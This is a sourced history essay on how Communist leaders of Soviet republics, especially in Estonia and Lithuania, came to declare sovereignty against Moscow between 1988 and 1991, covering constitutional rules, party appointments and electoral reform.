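# How Soviet republic leaders turned against Moscow: the sovereignty declarations of 1988 to 1991

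## The Soviet federation and what a declaration of sovereignty meant

In the sovereignty declarations of 1988 to 1991, parliaments inside the Soviet Union placed their own laws above union law. Estonia's parliament passed the first in November 1988. By December 1990 all fifteen republics had followed, and a year later the Soviet Union no longer existed. Nationalist movements pressed for the declarations in many republics, but the deputies who voted for them included many Communist officials who had risen by serving Moscow. Some of these officials defected, meaning that they stopped serving the centre (the all-union Soviet authorities in Moscow) and built up power in a republic against it. Ten years earlier such a move would have ended a career within weeks. The reasons lie partly in the Soviet constitution and much more in how the Communist Party chose the people who ran the republics.

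### Fifteen republics on paper

The Supreme Soviet of the USSR's *Constitution (Fundamental Law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977) set out the federal rules. The country consisted of fifteen union republics, each named after a nationality. Each had its own constitution, a parliament also called the Supreme Soviet, ministries and a branch of the Communist Party (Russia, the largest, had no separate branch until 1990). Article 76 described a union republic as a sovereign state. Under Article 72 it could freely secede, and under Article 80 it could sign treaties and exchange diplomats with foreign countries.

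Other articles withdrew most of this. Under Article 73, the union controlled defence, state security, foreign trade, money and credit, union taxes, price and wage policy, the direction of the economy, and any other matter of all-union importance. Under Article 74, union law prevailed over republic law where the two differed.

Twenty autonomous republics ranked below the union republics, sixteen of them inside Russia. They too were ethnic units, such as Tatarstan, but each was part of a union republic and had no right to secede.

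The right of secession dates from the founding of the union in 1922 and was already in the constitution before 1977, as Article 17 of the 1936 text reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Stalin Constitution*. Wyman (1990), in *Soviet Constitutional Law*, quotes party documents from 1922 that show how seriously the founders took it. Stalin wanted to absorb Ukraine, Belarus, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Armenia into Russia, and complained to Lenin that young Communists there "refuse to accept the game of independence as just a game". Lenin preferred a federation of formally equal republics. Lev Kamenev, another party leader, advised writing a right of unilateral secession into the treaty, in a note whose stated aim was to preserve as much *formal* independence as possible. That December Lenin wrote that the party's authority would be enough to paralyse any quarrel between a republic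 and the centre.

Wyman, writing in a year when the union was visibly breaking up, calls the result a scam. The word is polemical, but the letters support the main point. The founders gave the republics rights but relied on the party to prevent their use. The party had a single chain of command for the whole country, and for almost seventy years nobody needed a procedure for secession. Moscow passed a law on how a republic could leave only in April 1990, some weeks after Lithuania had declared independence without one.

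### Who chose a republic's leader

Until 1990 the real ruler of a republic was the first secretary of its Communist Party. Party bodies filled or approved every important job under a system called the nomenklatura, a word that also came to mean the officials who held those jobs. The Politburo, the small group at the top of the Soviet party, approved each republic's first secretary.

Grybkauskas (2013), in *The Role of the Second Party Secretary*, reconstructed one such appointment, in Lithuania in 1974, from archives, memoirs and the notebook of the man who managed it. The steps were these:

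1. The first secretary died on 22 January. The second secretary, Valerii Kharazov, whom Moscow had sent to Lithuania in 1967, sounded out the republic's senior officials about a successor.
2. On 5 February Kharazov took a name, Petras Griškevičius, to two senior party figures in Moscow, Ivan Kapitonov and Mikhail Suslov. Suslov questioned Kharazov for two and a half hours and agreed. The Secretariat, the party office that handled appointments, approved the name the same day.
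3. Griškevičius went to Moscow to appear before the Politburo, almost certainly on 14 February. The trip was secret, and the future ruler of Lithuania made it as an ordinary train passenger.
4. On 18 February the Central Committee of the Lithuanian party met, an official from Moscow introduced Griškevičius from the podium, and the committee "elected" the candidate.

Moscow sent second secretaries like Kharazov to all the republics except the three Slavic ones (Russia, Ukraine and Belarus). They watched over local appointments, the courts and the KGB, and reported to Moscow. Lithuanian officials called them governors-general behind their backs. A second secretary expected Moscow to recall him after several years, so he had little reason to become loyal to the republic.

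Moscow could also dismiss republic leaders. Siegelbaum's *Shakeup of the Republic Leaderships* describes how Leonid Brezhnev's leadership replaced the first secretaries of Azerbaijan in 1969 and Georgia in 1972 in a drive against corruption. It removed Ukraine's Petro Shelest in 1972 for allowing too much Ukrainianisation in the schools and in party appointments. Voters had no part in these decisions.

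Between appointing a first secretary and dismissing him, though, Moscow mostly left him alone, so long as the economy grew, or appeared to, and nationalism stayed out of politics. Siegelbaum notes that Uzbekistan had the same first secretary from 1959 to 1983 and Estonia from 1950 to 1978. These men promoted their own people, tolerated a large unofficial economy and built followings that depended on them personally.

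A following of this kind could resist Moscow. In 1974 Suslov at first favoured another candidate, the head of the Lithuanian government, Juozas Maniušis. Lithuanian officials who disliked Maniušis got word to Brezhnev through the Ukrainian party leader, and some of them threatened to speak against Maniušis when the committee met. Kharazov then held his round of interviews. Of the 47 people in his notebook, 12 put Griškevičius first and none put Maniušis first. Moscow gave way, and Grybkauskas concludes that historians have overrated its control and underrated the local officials. Much of the evidence is Kharazov's recollection at over ninety, and the Politburo files for the period remain closed to scholars. The Lithuanians also blocked only one candidate, and they never disputed Moscow's right to make the decision.

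This is why the republics' sovereignty on paper did no harm to Moscow before 1988. To invoke Article 72, a parliament would have needed deputies the party had not picked and a leader the Politburo could not replace, and no republic had either. A first secretary had Moscow's approval and a loyal network at home, but only Moscow's approval kept him in office.

### The reforms that broke the chain

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, did not want to free the republics' leaders from Moscow's control. According to Buckley's *The Disintegration of the USSR* (2008), he turned to elections because his economic reforms were failing. Ministries and planners kept sending orders to factories as before, and he hoped political reform would make them accountable. A party conference backed the plan in June 1988, and Buckley suggests this may have been because many delegates did not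 grasp how radical it was.

The first change came on 1 December 1988, when the Supreme Soviet of the USSR passed the *Law of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics on changes and additions* (1988). The law created a new all-union parliament, the Congress of People's Deputies, with 2,250 members. Ordinary districts of equal size would fill 750 seats. Ethnic territories would fill another 750, including 32 for each union republic, whatever its population. Public organisations would fill the last 750, including 100 for the Communist Party. *Electoral Reform and the 1st Congress of People's Deputies of the USSR* (Ueno, 1990) sets out the accompanying election law. Any number of candidates could stand in a district, and a meeting of more than 500 local voters could nominate one. Polling stations had to have enough booths for people to vote in secret, though booths had scarcely mattered before,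 when most voters dropped an unmarked ballot into the box.

The same reform turned the republics' Supreme Soviets from ceremonial gatherings into permanent working parliaments. This mattered more for republic leaders than the new Congress did, because it made the chairmanship of a republic's Supreme Soviet a job worth having, and the chairman would owe that job to the deputies.

The vote of 26 March 1989 was only partly free. By Ueno's figures, 399 of the 1,500 districts had a single candidate, and only 65 of the 191 senior party secretaries who stood faced an opponent. But a winner needed more than half of the votes cast, and voters could cross out a name even when it was the only one on the ballot. Leningrad voters crossed out the name of the regional party chief, Iurii Solov'ev, a candidate member of the Politburo, who lost with 110,000 votes for and 130,000 against, according to Savranskaya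 (2019). Of the 77 regional first secretaries in Russia, 25 lost. Two days after the vote, Gorbachev told the Politburo that there was no simple answer to who had won, according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1989).

The Estonian result was probably the most instructive for republic leaders. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Soviet Party Officials Defeated* reported that the top three Estonian Communists each won more than 90 percent of the vote with the active backing of the Popular Front, a mass movement formed in 1988 to support reform. Several local party leaders lost to the Front's candidates. Ueno's list of the defeated includes the second secretary of the Estonian party, the post through which Moscow supervised a republic. Communists in Estonia now seemed safer with the local movement's support than with Moscow's alone, though one election in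 one small republic proves little.

The pressure was much weaker elsewhere. Official turnout was above 99.9 percent in every republic in 1984. In 1989 it fell to 82.5 percent in Lithuania and 71.9 percent in Armenia, but only to 96.1 percent in Turkmenistan and 97.0 percent in Kyrgyzstan. This suggests that the party could still get people to vote in Central Asia, and that leaders there had less to fear from the public.

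The second change was the election of new parliaments in the republics, most of them in 1990. In October 1989 the Soviet parliament voted by 254 to 85 to abolish the reserved seats in future elections. NZPA-Reuter's *Supreme Soviet snub* reported that the parliament also allowed republics to elect presidents directly, an idea that Gorbachev had criticised. Buckley regards the republic elections as fundamental to the unravelling of the union. Deputies now owed their seats to local voters, and a republic's leader owed his position to the deputies, so a first secretary who wanted to stay in power had to win a majority in a parliament that Moscow had not selected.

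The elections also varied in how free they were. Estonia's vote of 18 March 1990 was its first since 1940 in which many parties freely took part, according to *The Supreme Soviet Elections in Estonia* (1990), a report by the Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors human rights. *From Perestroika to Cold Civil War* (Park, 1991), a chronology by an Estonian scholar living through the events, describes the elections as largely free in the Baltic republics and in only some of the others.

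The third change was the end of the party's legal monopoly. Article 6 of the constitution gave the Communist Party the "leading and guiding role" in Soviet society. Reformers had campaigned against it since May 1989, and according to the Gorbachev Foundation, 200,000 people demonstrated in Moscow in February 1990 for a change to the constitution. In March, Gorbachev proposed amending the article and the Congress did so, which made other parties legal. The Politburo could still tell a republic's Communists whom it wanted as leader, but it no longer had constitutional grounds for expecting the republic's parliament to agree. A politician who fell out with the party could also keep a state office.

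Gorbachev moved his own position from party to state in the same month, when the Congress elected him president of the Soviet Union. He did not face a popular vote, and he held one of the hundred Congress seats reserved for the party. Wyman argued at the time that Gorbachev had given up the chance of a mandate by refusing to risk defeat. Leaders who had won contested seats in their republics had the mandate that he lacked.

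### Sovereignty and independence

A declaration of sovereignty reversed Article 74 by asserting that the republic's law would outrank union law on the republic's territory. Buckley defines such a declaration as a rejection of the centre's right to override republic legislation, and Park as a claimed right to veto all-union laws. The republic stayed in the union, and its leaders could go on bargaining over how much power the centre should keep. The immediate result was the "war of laws", in which each side passed acts that the other refused to recognise.

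A declaration of independence went further and claimed a separate state outside the Soviet Union. Article 72 had promised this on paper, but Moscow treated it far more seriously than a declaration of sovereignty and answered Lithuania's with an economic blockade. Communist officials could support sovereignty more easily because the word was already in the constitution and the claim did not require a break with the union. Supporting it also became easier with time. Five republics had declared sovereignty before Russia did in June 1990, and the other nine followed within about six months. Park writes that by then the supremacy of republic law had gone from heresy to norm.

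| Union republic | Declaration of sovereignty | Declaration of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 16 November 1988 | 20 August 1991 (transition from spring 1990) |
| Lithuania | 26 May 1989 | 11 March 1990 |
| Latvia | 28 July 1989 | 4 May 1990 (transition until 21 August 1991) |
| Azerbaijan | 23 September 1989 | 18 October 1991 |
| Georgia | 9 March 1990 | 9 April 1991 |
| Russia | 12 June 1990 | None; ratified the end of the union on 12 December 1991 |
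| Uzbekistan | 20 June 1990 | 1 September 1991 |
| Moldova | 23 June 1990 | 27 August 1991 |
| Ukraine | 16 July 1990 | 24 August 1991 |
| Belarus | 27 July 1990 | 25 August 1991 |
| Turkmenistan | 22 August 1990 | 27 October 1991 |
| Armenia | 23 August 1990 | 21 September 1991 (referendum) |
| Tajikistan | 24 August 1990 | 9 September 1991 |
| Kazakhstan | 25 October 1990 | 16 December 1991 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 15 December 1990 | 31 August 1991 |

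Sources disagree on several of these dates. Park puts Russia's declaration on 11 June, a day before the usual date, and counts a Georgian act of November 1989 as well as the one of March 1990. Some histories date the Lithuanian declaration to 18 May 1989. Armenia's act of August 1990 is the hardest to classify. Park describes it as more radical than the others and oriented towards independence, so it could fairly go in either column.

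The date of a republic's independence depends on which act is counted. Park treats the Estonian and Latvian measures of spring 1990 as the start of transition periods, but some lists give 8 May 1990 as Estonia's date of independence. In other republics, parliament declared independence and voters confirmed it later. The Helsinki Commission's *Presidential elections and independence referendums in the Baltic States, the Soviet Union* records Ukraine's referendum on 1 December 1991 and Uzbekistan's on 29 December. The Uzbek vote came almost four months after the republic's declaration and three days after the Soviet parliament had voted to dissolve the union.

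## Estonia, 1988: the first republic to claim a veto over Soviet law

On 16 November 1988 the Estonian parliament passed the first declaration of sovereignty by a Soviet republic, by 258 votes to 1 with 5 abstentions. Voters had elected this parliament in 1985 from ballots with a single approved name in each district, and they would not elect another until March 1990. The later reform of the republic parliaments therefore cannot explain the vote. By November 1988, though, the deputies were under heavy pressure from outside the chamber, and their party had a new leader.

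### Protest and a new first secretary

The protests began over a plan to mine phosphate in north-eastern Estonia, which leaked in February 1987. The mine would have damaged the land and brought in about 30,000 workers from other republics. Laidna (2016), in *16. novembri 1988. aasta suveräänsusdeklaratsioon*, a history thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the workers were the real grievance and that pollution was safer to complain about. According to Brzechczyn's *On the Process of Liberation of the Baltic Countries*, ethnic Estonians fell from 88 percent of the population in 1939 to 65 percent in 1979. The republic's government wanted to go on with the survey work, but in November 1987 it gave in and called off construction until 1990.

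That year four Estonian liberals also published a plan for economic autonomy, according to Country Studies' *The Pursuit of Independence, 1985-91*. Under the plan, Estonia would finance itself, manage its own natural resources and deal with other republics directly. Kohan (1988) reports in *Estonia*, written for Time magazine, that offices in Moscow set the price of cinema tickets and the recipes for Estonian bakeries, and that only 13 percent of the economy was under Estonian control. Gorbachev had unintentionally promoted the idea of autonomy when he complained, on a visit in February 1987, that Estonia ran a trade deficit with the rest of the union. According to Laidna, the remark encouraged Estonians to work out what separate accounts would look like.

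The first secretary, Karl Vaino, an Estonian born in Siberia, had little interest in any of this. In April 1988 the writers' and artists' unions demanded that he and the prime minister resign. In the same month reformers founded the Popular Front, which Brzechczyn calls the first organisation of its kind in the Soviet Union. It declared its support for perestroika, Gorbachev's reform programme, and many of its members were Communists, so the party could hardly treat it as an enemy. Laidna writes that opponents of Vaino inside the party made up a third of the Front by the summer. Vaino made more opponents that spring when he put forward a list of 32 names for Estonia's 32 places at the June party conference in Moscow, although local branches had already begun to choose candidates democratically.

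In mid-June the Politburo politely recalled him to Moscow, placing him at the disposal of the Central Committee. His successor was Vaino Väljas, the Soviet ambassador to Nicaragua, a posting that Kohan describes as diplomatic exile. According to Laidna, Väljas was chosen because Estonian party activists recommended him and Gorbachev knew him personally. The Politburo therefore still chose Estonia's leader in the summer of 1988, just as it had chosen Lithuania's in 1974.

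Väljas nevertheless moved the party closer to the Front within weeks. The party's platform for the June conference called for economic self-management and more sovereignty for the republics. In September its Central Committee adopted a programme based largely on the demands of the Front and the writers' and artists' unions. Laidna describes that autumn as one of the high points in the Estonian party's history, because the party had become popular with the public.

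### The quarrel over Gorbachev's amendments

In late October Moscow published a draft of the constitutional changes that would create the Congress of People's Deputies. Gorbachev presented them as a step towards democracy. Estonians mostly read them as a transfer of power to the centre, and they had several specific complaints, which Kohan sets out:

- The seats reserved for public organisations would in effect give their members a second vote, and the republics would count for less.
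- The new Supreme Soviet of the USSR would have authority over regional economic programmes, which threatened the autonomy plan.
- Its Presidium, the small standing body at the top of the parliament, could impose "special forms of administration" anywhere in an emergency. The draft did not define the phrase.

Estonian deputies added that no republic had taken part in drafting the changes. Some feared that Moscow would declare phosphate a resource of all-union importance and open the mine after all. Many Estonians also believed that the changes would abolish the right to secede.

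Between 800,000 and 900,000 people signed petitions in the weeks before the session, in a republic of about 1.6 million. Gorbachev received Estonian officials on 9 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Summons Estonian Leaders* reported that the Kremlin listened but did not support their demands. It also reported that Politburo members left for the three Baltic republics two days later to urge restraint. Viktor Chebrikov, the former KGB chief and the Politburo member who went to Estonia, warned factory workers that they could gain sovereignty and lose everything else.

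### What the deputies passed

Estonian radio and television broadcast the session live. *Soviet Union Political Affairs* (1989), published by the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, contains much of the debate, translated from reports in a Tallinn newspaper. Most speakers assumed that Estonia needed protection from union laws and argued about how to provide it. Article 74 of both the Estonian and Soviet constitutions dealt with the precedence of union law, and the deputies had two drafts for rewriting the Estonian article.

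Two deputies, Laak and Preiman, had written the first draft. Laak was a senior party official, the first secretary of the party committee in Tartu, Estonia's second city. Their draft was the boldest proposal under discussion, since a union law would take effect in Estonia only after the Estonian parliament had approved it. Lawyers produced the second draft about two days before the session. It would let Estonia suspend or limit a union act that violated its sovereignty, intruded on its jurisdiction or ignored local conditions.

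Laak himself had come to support the lawyers' draft. It covered regulations as well as laws, and old acts as well as new ones, and parliament would not have to debate every law that Moscow passed. Edgar Savisaar, a leader of the Popular Front, disagreed. He read it as applying union laws automatically unless Estonia objected. The republic would have to spot each harmful act in time, and every objection would look like a new provocation. He would rather risk approving a good law late than let a bad one take effect unnoticed.

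The deputies settled on something in between. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Estonia Claims Rights as a Sovereign Land*, Soviet laws would take effect "upon their registration by the Presidium" of Estonia's Supreme Soviet, under procedures the Presidium would regulate. Kohan reports that the parliament also gained the right to suspend or limit union legislation. Soviet laws would thus need Estonian action before they applied, as Savisaar wanted, but that action would come from a small body instead of the full chamber. Arnold Rüütel, who chaired the Presidium, was in effect the republic's president. The newspaper found the wording somewhat vague and attributed this to a last-minute compromise. The vagueness probably suited Rüütel, since he could let routine laws through and choose which ones to fight over.

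The amendments passed by 254 votes to 7. They also transferred ownership of land and natural resources from the Soviet state to Estonia, guaranteed a right to private property, strengthened civil rights and gave legal standing to mass movements such as the Popular Front. Kohan adds that state property passed to the republic too. Most large factories in Estonia answered to ministries in Moscow, so this claim was potentially the most expensive one for the central government. In 1990 Estonia went further and stopped paying into the union budget.

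The short declaration blames Stalinism and the stagnation that followed for Estonia's damaged environment, its weak economy and the shrinking share of Estonians in the population. It defines sovereignty as supreme power over the territory, exercised by Estonia's own parliament, government and courts, and declares Estonian laws supreme. Changes to the Soviet constitution would apply in Estonia only after the Estonian parliament had approved them and amended Estonia's constitution to match. During the debate, a deputy named Põldroos complained that this last provision had been in the draft the evening before and was now missing. It is in the final text, so the deputies evidently insisted on restoring it.

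A new union treaty would settle Estonia's future status within the Soviet Union. Deputies were willing to leave defence and foreign relations to Moscow, and Laak dismissed talk of leaving the union as politically naive. The parliament had planned to demand that Moscow withdraw Gorbachev's amendments, but Soviet leaders hinted that this would be pointless, and the deputies voted unanimously to ask for changes instead.

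Opinion in the republic was more divided than the near-unanimous votes suggest. Only about 60 percent of the population was Estonian by then, and many of the others opposed a veto. A deputy from Sillamäe, an industrial town in the north-east, reported that the town council had approved Moscow's drafts and condemned any attempt to block union laws. A deputy from nearby Narva had seen the text of the Estonian amendments only that morning and wanted a referendum. Another deputy said that more than 100,000 people had attended rallies and workplace meetings the day before, where participants backed resolutions and instructions to their deputies. Intermovement, an organisation of mainly Russian-speaking workers, claimed 90,000 members.

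Savisaar replied by citing a poll in which 90 percent of Estonians and 53 percent of non-Estonians wanted the republic's law to prevail where it conflicted with Soviet law. The figure for non-Estonians is surprisingly high, and it came from a politician arguing for the amendment. But even if it is somewhat inflated, non-Estonians were divided, and opinion in the Russian-speaking towns did not represent all of them.

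### Moscow's answer

Moscow's first response was mild. The day after the vote, the Soviet news agency Tass announced that the Estonian acts conflicted with the Soviet constitution and that the Presidium of the USSR Supreme Soviet would discuss them with Estonian representatives present. Gorbachev, who was visiting India, praised Estonia for its pioneering work and admitted that Moscow had made mistakes in dealing with it.

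The Presidium met on Saturday 26 November and ruled the Estonian acts unconstitutional and invalid. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Vows to End Unrest, Uphold Unity* (1988) describes Gorbachev pounding the table as he said that the acts had no legal force. Soviet television broadcast the speech the next evening. Gorbachev told Rüütel that he should have warned Estonians of the consequences. Rüütel defended the declaration but got almost no support. The newspaper lists Armenia, Georgia, Latvia and Lithuania as like-minded republics that gave way to the Kremlin. *Gorbaciov duro* (Chiesa, 1988), an Italian correspondent's account, is slightly more favorable to the Latvian and Lithuanian leaders, reporting that they at least asked for more autonomy.

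Gorbachev also made concessions at the same meeting. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Revised Amendments Would Protect 'Sovereign Rights'*, the drafters had revised more than half of the proposed constitutional amendments in response to criticism. Officials said the new union parliament would have narrower powers than in the first draft. Gorbachev promised to protect the republics' "sovereign rights" and to address their relations with the centre in the next stage of reform. After ten minutes of scolding, he told the Presidium that Estonia had raised many legitimate questions.

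The full Soviet parliament met three days later. Sergi (1988) noted in the Italian newspaper *L'Unità* that Gorbachev's opening speech did not mention Estonia's complaints directly and left them to other deputies. On 30 November, Rüütel addressed the 1,500-member parliament after a series of speakers had attacked his republic, one of them saying that it was undermining the unity of the state. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Estonia Leader Defends Fight for Autonomy*, he answered that economic and environmental problems had led to the declaration. He welcomed some of the revisions but said that Estonia still preferred keeping the existing Supreme Soviet to creating the Congress, the core of Gorbachev's plan. The parliament passed the plan the next day.

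About a week later, the Estonian parliament voted again and stood by its veto. Deputies reasoned that the session in Moscow had not specifically declared their decision illegal. But the majority was now only 150 to 91, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Estonia Defies Moscow, Claims Right to Veto*. Only seven deputies had voted against the amendments in November, so Moscow's ruling had clearly frightened or persuaded many of them.

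### Nobody lost his job

Moscow did not punish the leaders, although it had removed Ukraine's Petro Shelest in 1972 for much less and had replaced Estonia's first secretary only five months earlier. On the weekend of the ruling, two party secretaries in Azerbaijan lost their posts after riots in their districts. Väljas was still in office the following year, when he met a reporter for Time's *Soviet Union Cry Independence*. Rüütel was still in office in the spring of 1990, when Gorbachev telephoned to ask which law now applied in Estonia. According to Time's *Estonia*, Rüütel answered that it was Estonian law.

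The parliament even promoted Indrek Toome, the Estonian party's secretary for ideology, to prime minister at the November session. On 24 December *Izvestia*, a Soviet government newspaper, printed a respectful interview in which he argued that Estonia's links with other republics need not run through Moscow.

Gorbachev's reasons for holding back can only be inferred. He had chosen Väljas himself, and sacking him would have meant admitting a mistake within half a year. The Estonian party, government and parliament had acted together, so a new first secretary would have faced the same deputies and petitions. Gorbachev was also trying to persuade the country that elected bodies should have real power, and the army was already busy in Armenia and Azerbaijan. He may simply have thought a ruling of invalidity was enough.

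Other republic leaders learned from Estonia that they could defy Moscow on a constitutional question, receive a public reprimand and keep their posts, which had not been true under Brezhnev. However, no other republic declared sovereignty for another six months, and the four that had sympathised with Estonia backed down when Gorbachev confronted them. Estonia's leaders had also claimed less than independence, so their survival was no assurance to anyone who wanted to go further.

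### Followers of opinion or believers?

Väljas and Rüütel can be seen as officials who changed sides to keep their positions, and the order of events supports this view. In 1987 the Estonian leadership defended the phosphate surveys and tried to stop the new heritage societies from meeting. The party adopted the programme of sovereignty after the Front and the cultural unions had made it popular. In the November debate, deputy after deputy cited instructions from voters, and one said that he could not look his constituents in the eye if the amendment failed. The leadership also tended to moderate the demands that reached it from below. Rüütel's Presidium sent the session the weaker draft of Article 74, and the missing sentence in the declaration disappeared just before the Presidium met. Changing sides helped the top Estonian Communists in the elections of March 1989, which they won easily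 with the Front's backing.

Other evidence suggests that Väljas and Rüütel shared the national cause, at least in its moderate form. Väljas took up republic sovereignty in his first weeks as leader, months before the mass petition and the publication of the new election rules. He owed his return from Nicaragua to Gorbachev, and if he had been purely cautious, he might have tried harder to please him. Rüütel defended the declaration to Gorbachev in person when every sympathetic republic had yielded, and again four days later before a hostile parliament, without knowing whether he would keep his job. Memoirs and biographies of the two men came out in the 2000s, but they cannot settle the question because independence had by then made patriotism the better motive to claim.

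The two motives are hard to separate because in Estonia both were reasons to take the same course. Public pressure seems to explain the timing better, since these officials had shown little sign of such views while Karl Vaino was in charge. It explains less well Rüütel's refusal to back down in Moscow, where four other leaders did and doing so would have been easy to excuse.

Both readings may also exaggerate how far the men thought they were breaking with Moscow. In 1988 an Estonian Communist could still believe that he was serving Moscow's programme better than Moscow's lawyers were. Väljas was carrying out reforms that Gorbachev had sent him home to make. Marju Lauristin, a leader of the Popular Front, said after the vote that Gorbachev would come to see it as support for perestroika.

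### Latvia and the export of the model

Lithuania, whose Communist Party later broke away from the Soviet party, declared sovereignty in May 1989. Latvia followed on 28 July, the date given in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Baltic Republics Achieve Independence*. Its parliament, like Estonia's, had been chosen in single-candidate elections, and a popular front founded in October 1988 was pressing it to act. Hackmann (2021), in *Baltic national movements, 1986-1992. Origins, trajectories, agendas*, attributes the similarities between the three countries' movements to their shared history of annexation in 1940, and some of the differences to the scale of Russian-speaking immigration. Immigration was the greatest concern in Latvia, where Latvians had fallen from 76 percent of the population in 1939 to 54 percent in 1979, so a leader who relied on Latvian support alone had only a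 thin majority behind him.

For *The Baltic popular movements and the disintegration of the Soviet Union* (1993), Muiznieks interviewed movement leaders and read the official and unofficial press. He found that Baltic activists made a concerted effort to "export their revolutions" to the rest of the union. He returned to the subject in *The influence of the Baltic popular movements* (1995). By his account, the Balts acted partly from ideology and partly because they needed allies against both Moscow and opponents of change at home.

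The three Baltic republics needed allies because they had only 7.8 million people between them in a country of more than 280 million. Laak had warned the Estonian parliament that they would again be in the minority in any vote in Moscow. Estonia had begun looking for support before the declaration passed. Its Academy of Sciences sent its objections to the academies of the other republics. Estonian deputies asked for a constitutional commission in which every republic would have an equal voice, and they proposed adding their new Article 74 to the Soviet constitution so that all fifteen republics would have the same right. One deputy said the Lithuanians would surely telephone that night to ask how the vote had gone. Cooperation between the republics later became more practical. When the authorities in Belarus would not let a popular front hold its founding congress in Minsk, the delegates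 met in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, in June 1989.

Muiznieks concludes that movements elsewhere copied the Baltic model or took inspiration from it. But he interviewed the people who had spread the model, who had some reason to rate their own influence highly, and several republics had grievances unrelated to the Balts. Armenians and Georgians were protesting against Gorbachev's amendments in the same month as the Estonians. The Balts could offer a method that had already worked once: a mass movement that professed loyalty to perestroika, Communists who belonged to it, and an official parliament's declaration that stopped short of secession.

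Their most valuable ally was Russia. In January 1991, after Soviet troops attacked civilians in Vilnius, Boris Yeltsin, the chairman of Russia's parliament, went to Tallinn and signed a treaty with Rüütel in which the two republics recognised each other's sovereignty.

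## Lithuania, 1989 to 1991: a republic's Communist Party leaves the Soviet party

On 20 December 1989 the Lithuanian Communist Party voted to leave the Communist Party of the Soviet Union. Lithuania's parliament had declared sovereignty seven months earlier, and Moscow had tolerated it. The party's departure was more dangerous because Moscow appointed and dismissed the republics' rulers through the Soviet party. A first secretary who took his party out of it could keep his post without Moscow's approval.

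Half a century earlier, Juozas Urbšys, the foreign minister of independent Lithuania, had asked Stalin whether a Soviet republic could really leave the union. Stalin said that it could, but that each republic had its own Communist Party to make sure it never wished to (Urbšys's book, quoted in Kučinskas, 1991, *Lithuania's Independence*).

Gorbachev still counted on the party to hold the Soviet Union together. In January 1990 he told Lithuanian factory workers that he wanted fully sovereign republics held together by a single Soviet party. He was willing to turn the state into a real federation but not the party, because he thought a federal party would quickly break up into rival nationalist groups.

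### Brazauskas and Sąjūdis

Petras Griškevičius, whom Moscow had approved as first secretary in 1974, died in 1987, and a conservative official, Ringaudas Songaila, succeeded him. Country Studies' *The Move Toward Independence, 1987-91* describes how quickly Songaila lost control of events. On 3 June 1988 a meeting of intellectuals at the Academy of Sciences founded the group that became Sąjūdis ("Movement"), Lithuania's counterpart to the Estonian Popular Front. Half the members of its council were Communists. Party leaders stayed away from its rallies at first, but by the middle of the summer they could no longer do so. Algirdas Brazauskas, the party secretary for industry, went to one on 24 June.

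Brazauskas replaced Songaila in October. He was an engineer and economist who had risen through the party and government. Cornwell (2010), in *Algirdas Brazauskas*, describes him as a gradualist by instinct who believed in reform from within. That month he gave a warm speech at Sąjūdis's founding congress and returned Vilnius cathedral to the Catholic Church, which mattered greatly because Catholicism was bound up with Lithuanian nationalism. Sąjūdis chose as its chairman Vytautas Landsbergis, a professor of musicology who had never joined the party.

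In the Soviet elections of March 1989, Sąjūdis won 36 of Lithuania's 42 district seats. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that a Lithuanian party secretary admitted defeat after the first 33 results. More than half of the winners belonged to the Communist Party, but most of them had run with Sąjūdis against official candidates, and only three were the party's own nominees. Lithuanians were evidently willing to vote for Communists, but not for the party's nominees. Brazauskas won his seat after Sąjūdis chose not to oppose him.

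Notes of the Politburo's 11 May discussion of the Baltic republics are in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *CPSU Politburo Discussion of the Memorandum of Six Politburo members* (1989). Vadim Medvedev, the party secretary for ideology, warned against taking comfort from the number of Communists elected, since most were active in the popular fronts. But after the three Baltic first secretaries had left the room, Gorbachev said that "we trust all three of them" and that Moscow should avoid driving them into an open break.

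The Lithuanians tested Gorbachev's patience throughout 1989. At the new Congress of People's Deputies, they objected to a proposed constitutional review committee that could have overruled Lithuanian laws. Almost the whole delegation walked out, and Gorbachev dropped the proposal for the time being. In August, after nearly two million people formed a human chain from Tallinn to Vilnius, he interrupted his holiday to telephone Brazauskas. A Lithuanian official told reporters that Gorbachev had also called a few days earlier, apparently to warn Brazauskas against letting matters go too far, according to The Press (1989), a New Zealand newspaper.

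By the autumn of 1989, some of Gorbachev's colleagues expected to lose the Baltic republics. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov told the Politburo on 9 November that the Balts were negotiating only to buy time and would vote to leave as soon as they had won their elections, according to notes of the meeting (National Security Archive, *Document No. 12*, 1989). He was more afraid of Russia and Ukraine. Gorbachev doubted that fuel prices could keep the Balts in the union, but he wanted them to feel that separation would condemn them to a miserable existence.

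### The congress of December 1989

Brazauskas opened the party congress by telling the delegates that the party had almost lost its authority to govern because it had been complicit in Stalinism and slow to reform. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lithuania Leader Urges Split With Soviet Party*, he acknowledged that the party had little chance of winning the republic's elections in February. Most observers expected Communist candidates to win perhaps 35 percent of the seats. He argued that the party could lead again only if it broke with Moscow. Few officials who defected in these years stated an electoral motive so openly.

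Brazauskas was less open about whether Lithuania would leave the union. The new party programme made restoring Lithuanian statehood its main task, but he spoke of a future "in a union of sovereign states" from which a republic could later secede. Arvydas Juozaitis, a leader of Sąjūdis, was blunter and called the split a dress rehearsal for Lithuania's own declaration of independence.

The Los Angeles Times' *Lithuanian Party Cuts Its Ties to Moscow* gives the main arguments from the two-day debate. Kazimiera Prunskienė, an economist who became prime minister the following spring, said that Lithuania could hardly run its own economy through a party that took orders from people who opposed its doing so. Others proposed staying in the Soviet party and reforming it. One delegate said this would make the Lithuanians "a sovereign little fish in the belly of a whale". Most of the opposition to leaving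 came from Russians and Poles, along with 40 military officers. A tractor driver from a collective farm near Vilnius predicted that independence would annihilate the party.

The opponents asked for a secret ballot because they feared reprisals, but the majority insisted on publishing how each delegate voted. The result was 855 to 160. Some reports put the opposition at 178, the number of the 1,033 delegates who did not vote in favour. The open vote may have increased the majority a little, since a delegate who planned to stand for election in February would have had to defend a vote for Moscow. But the effect cannot have been large, because delegates had chosen the open vote by a similar margin, about five to one.

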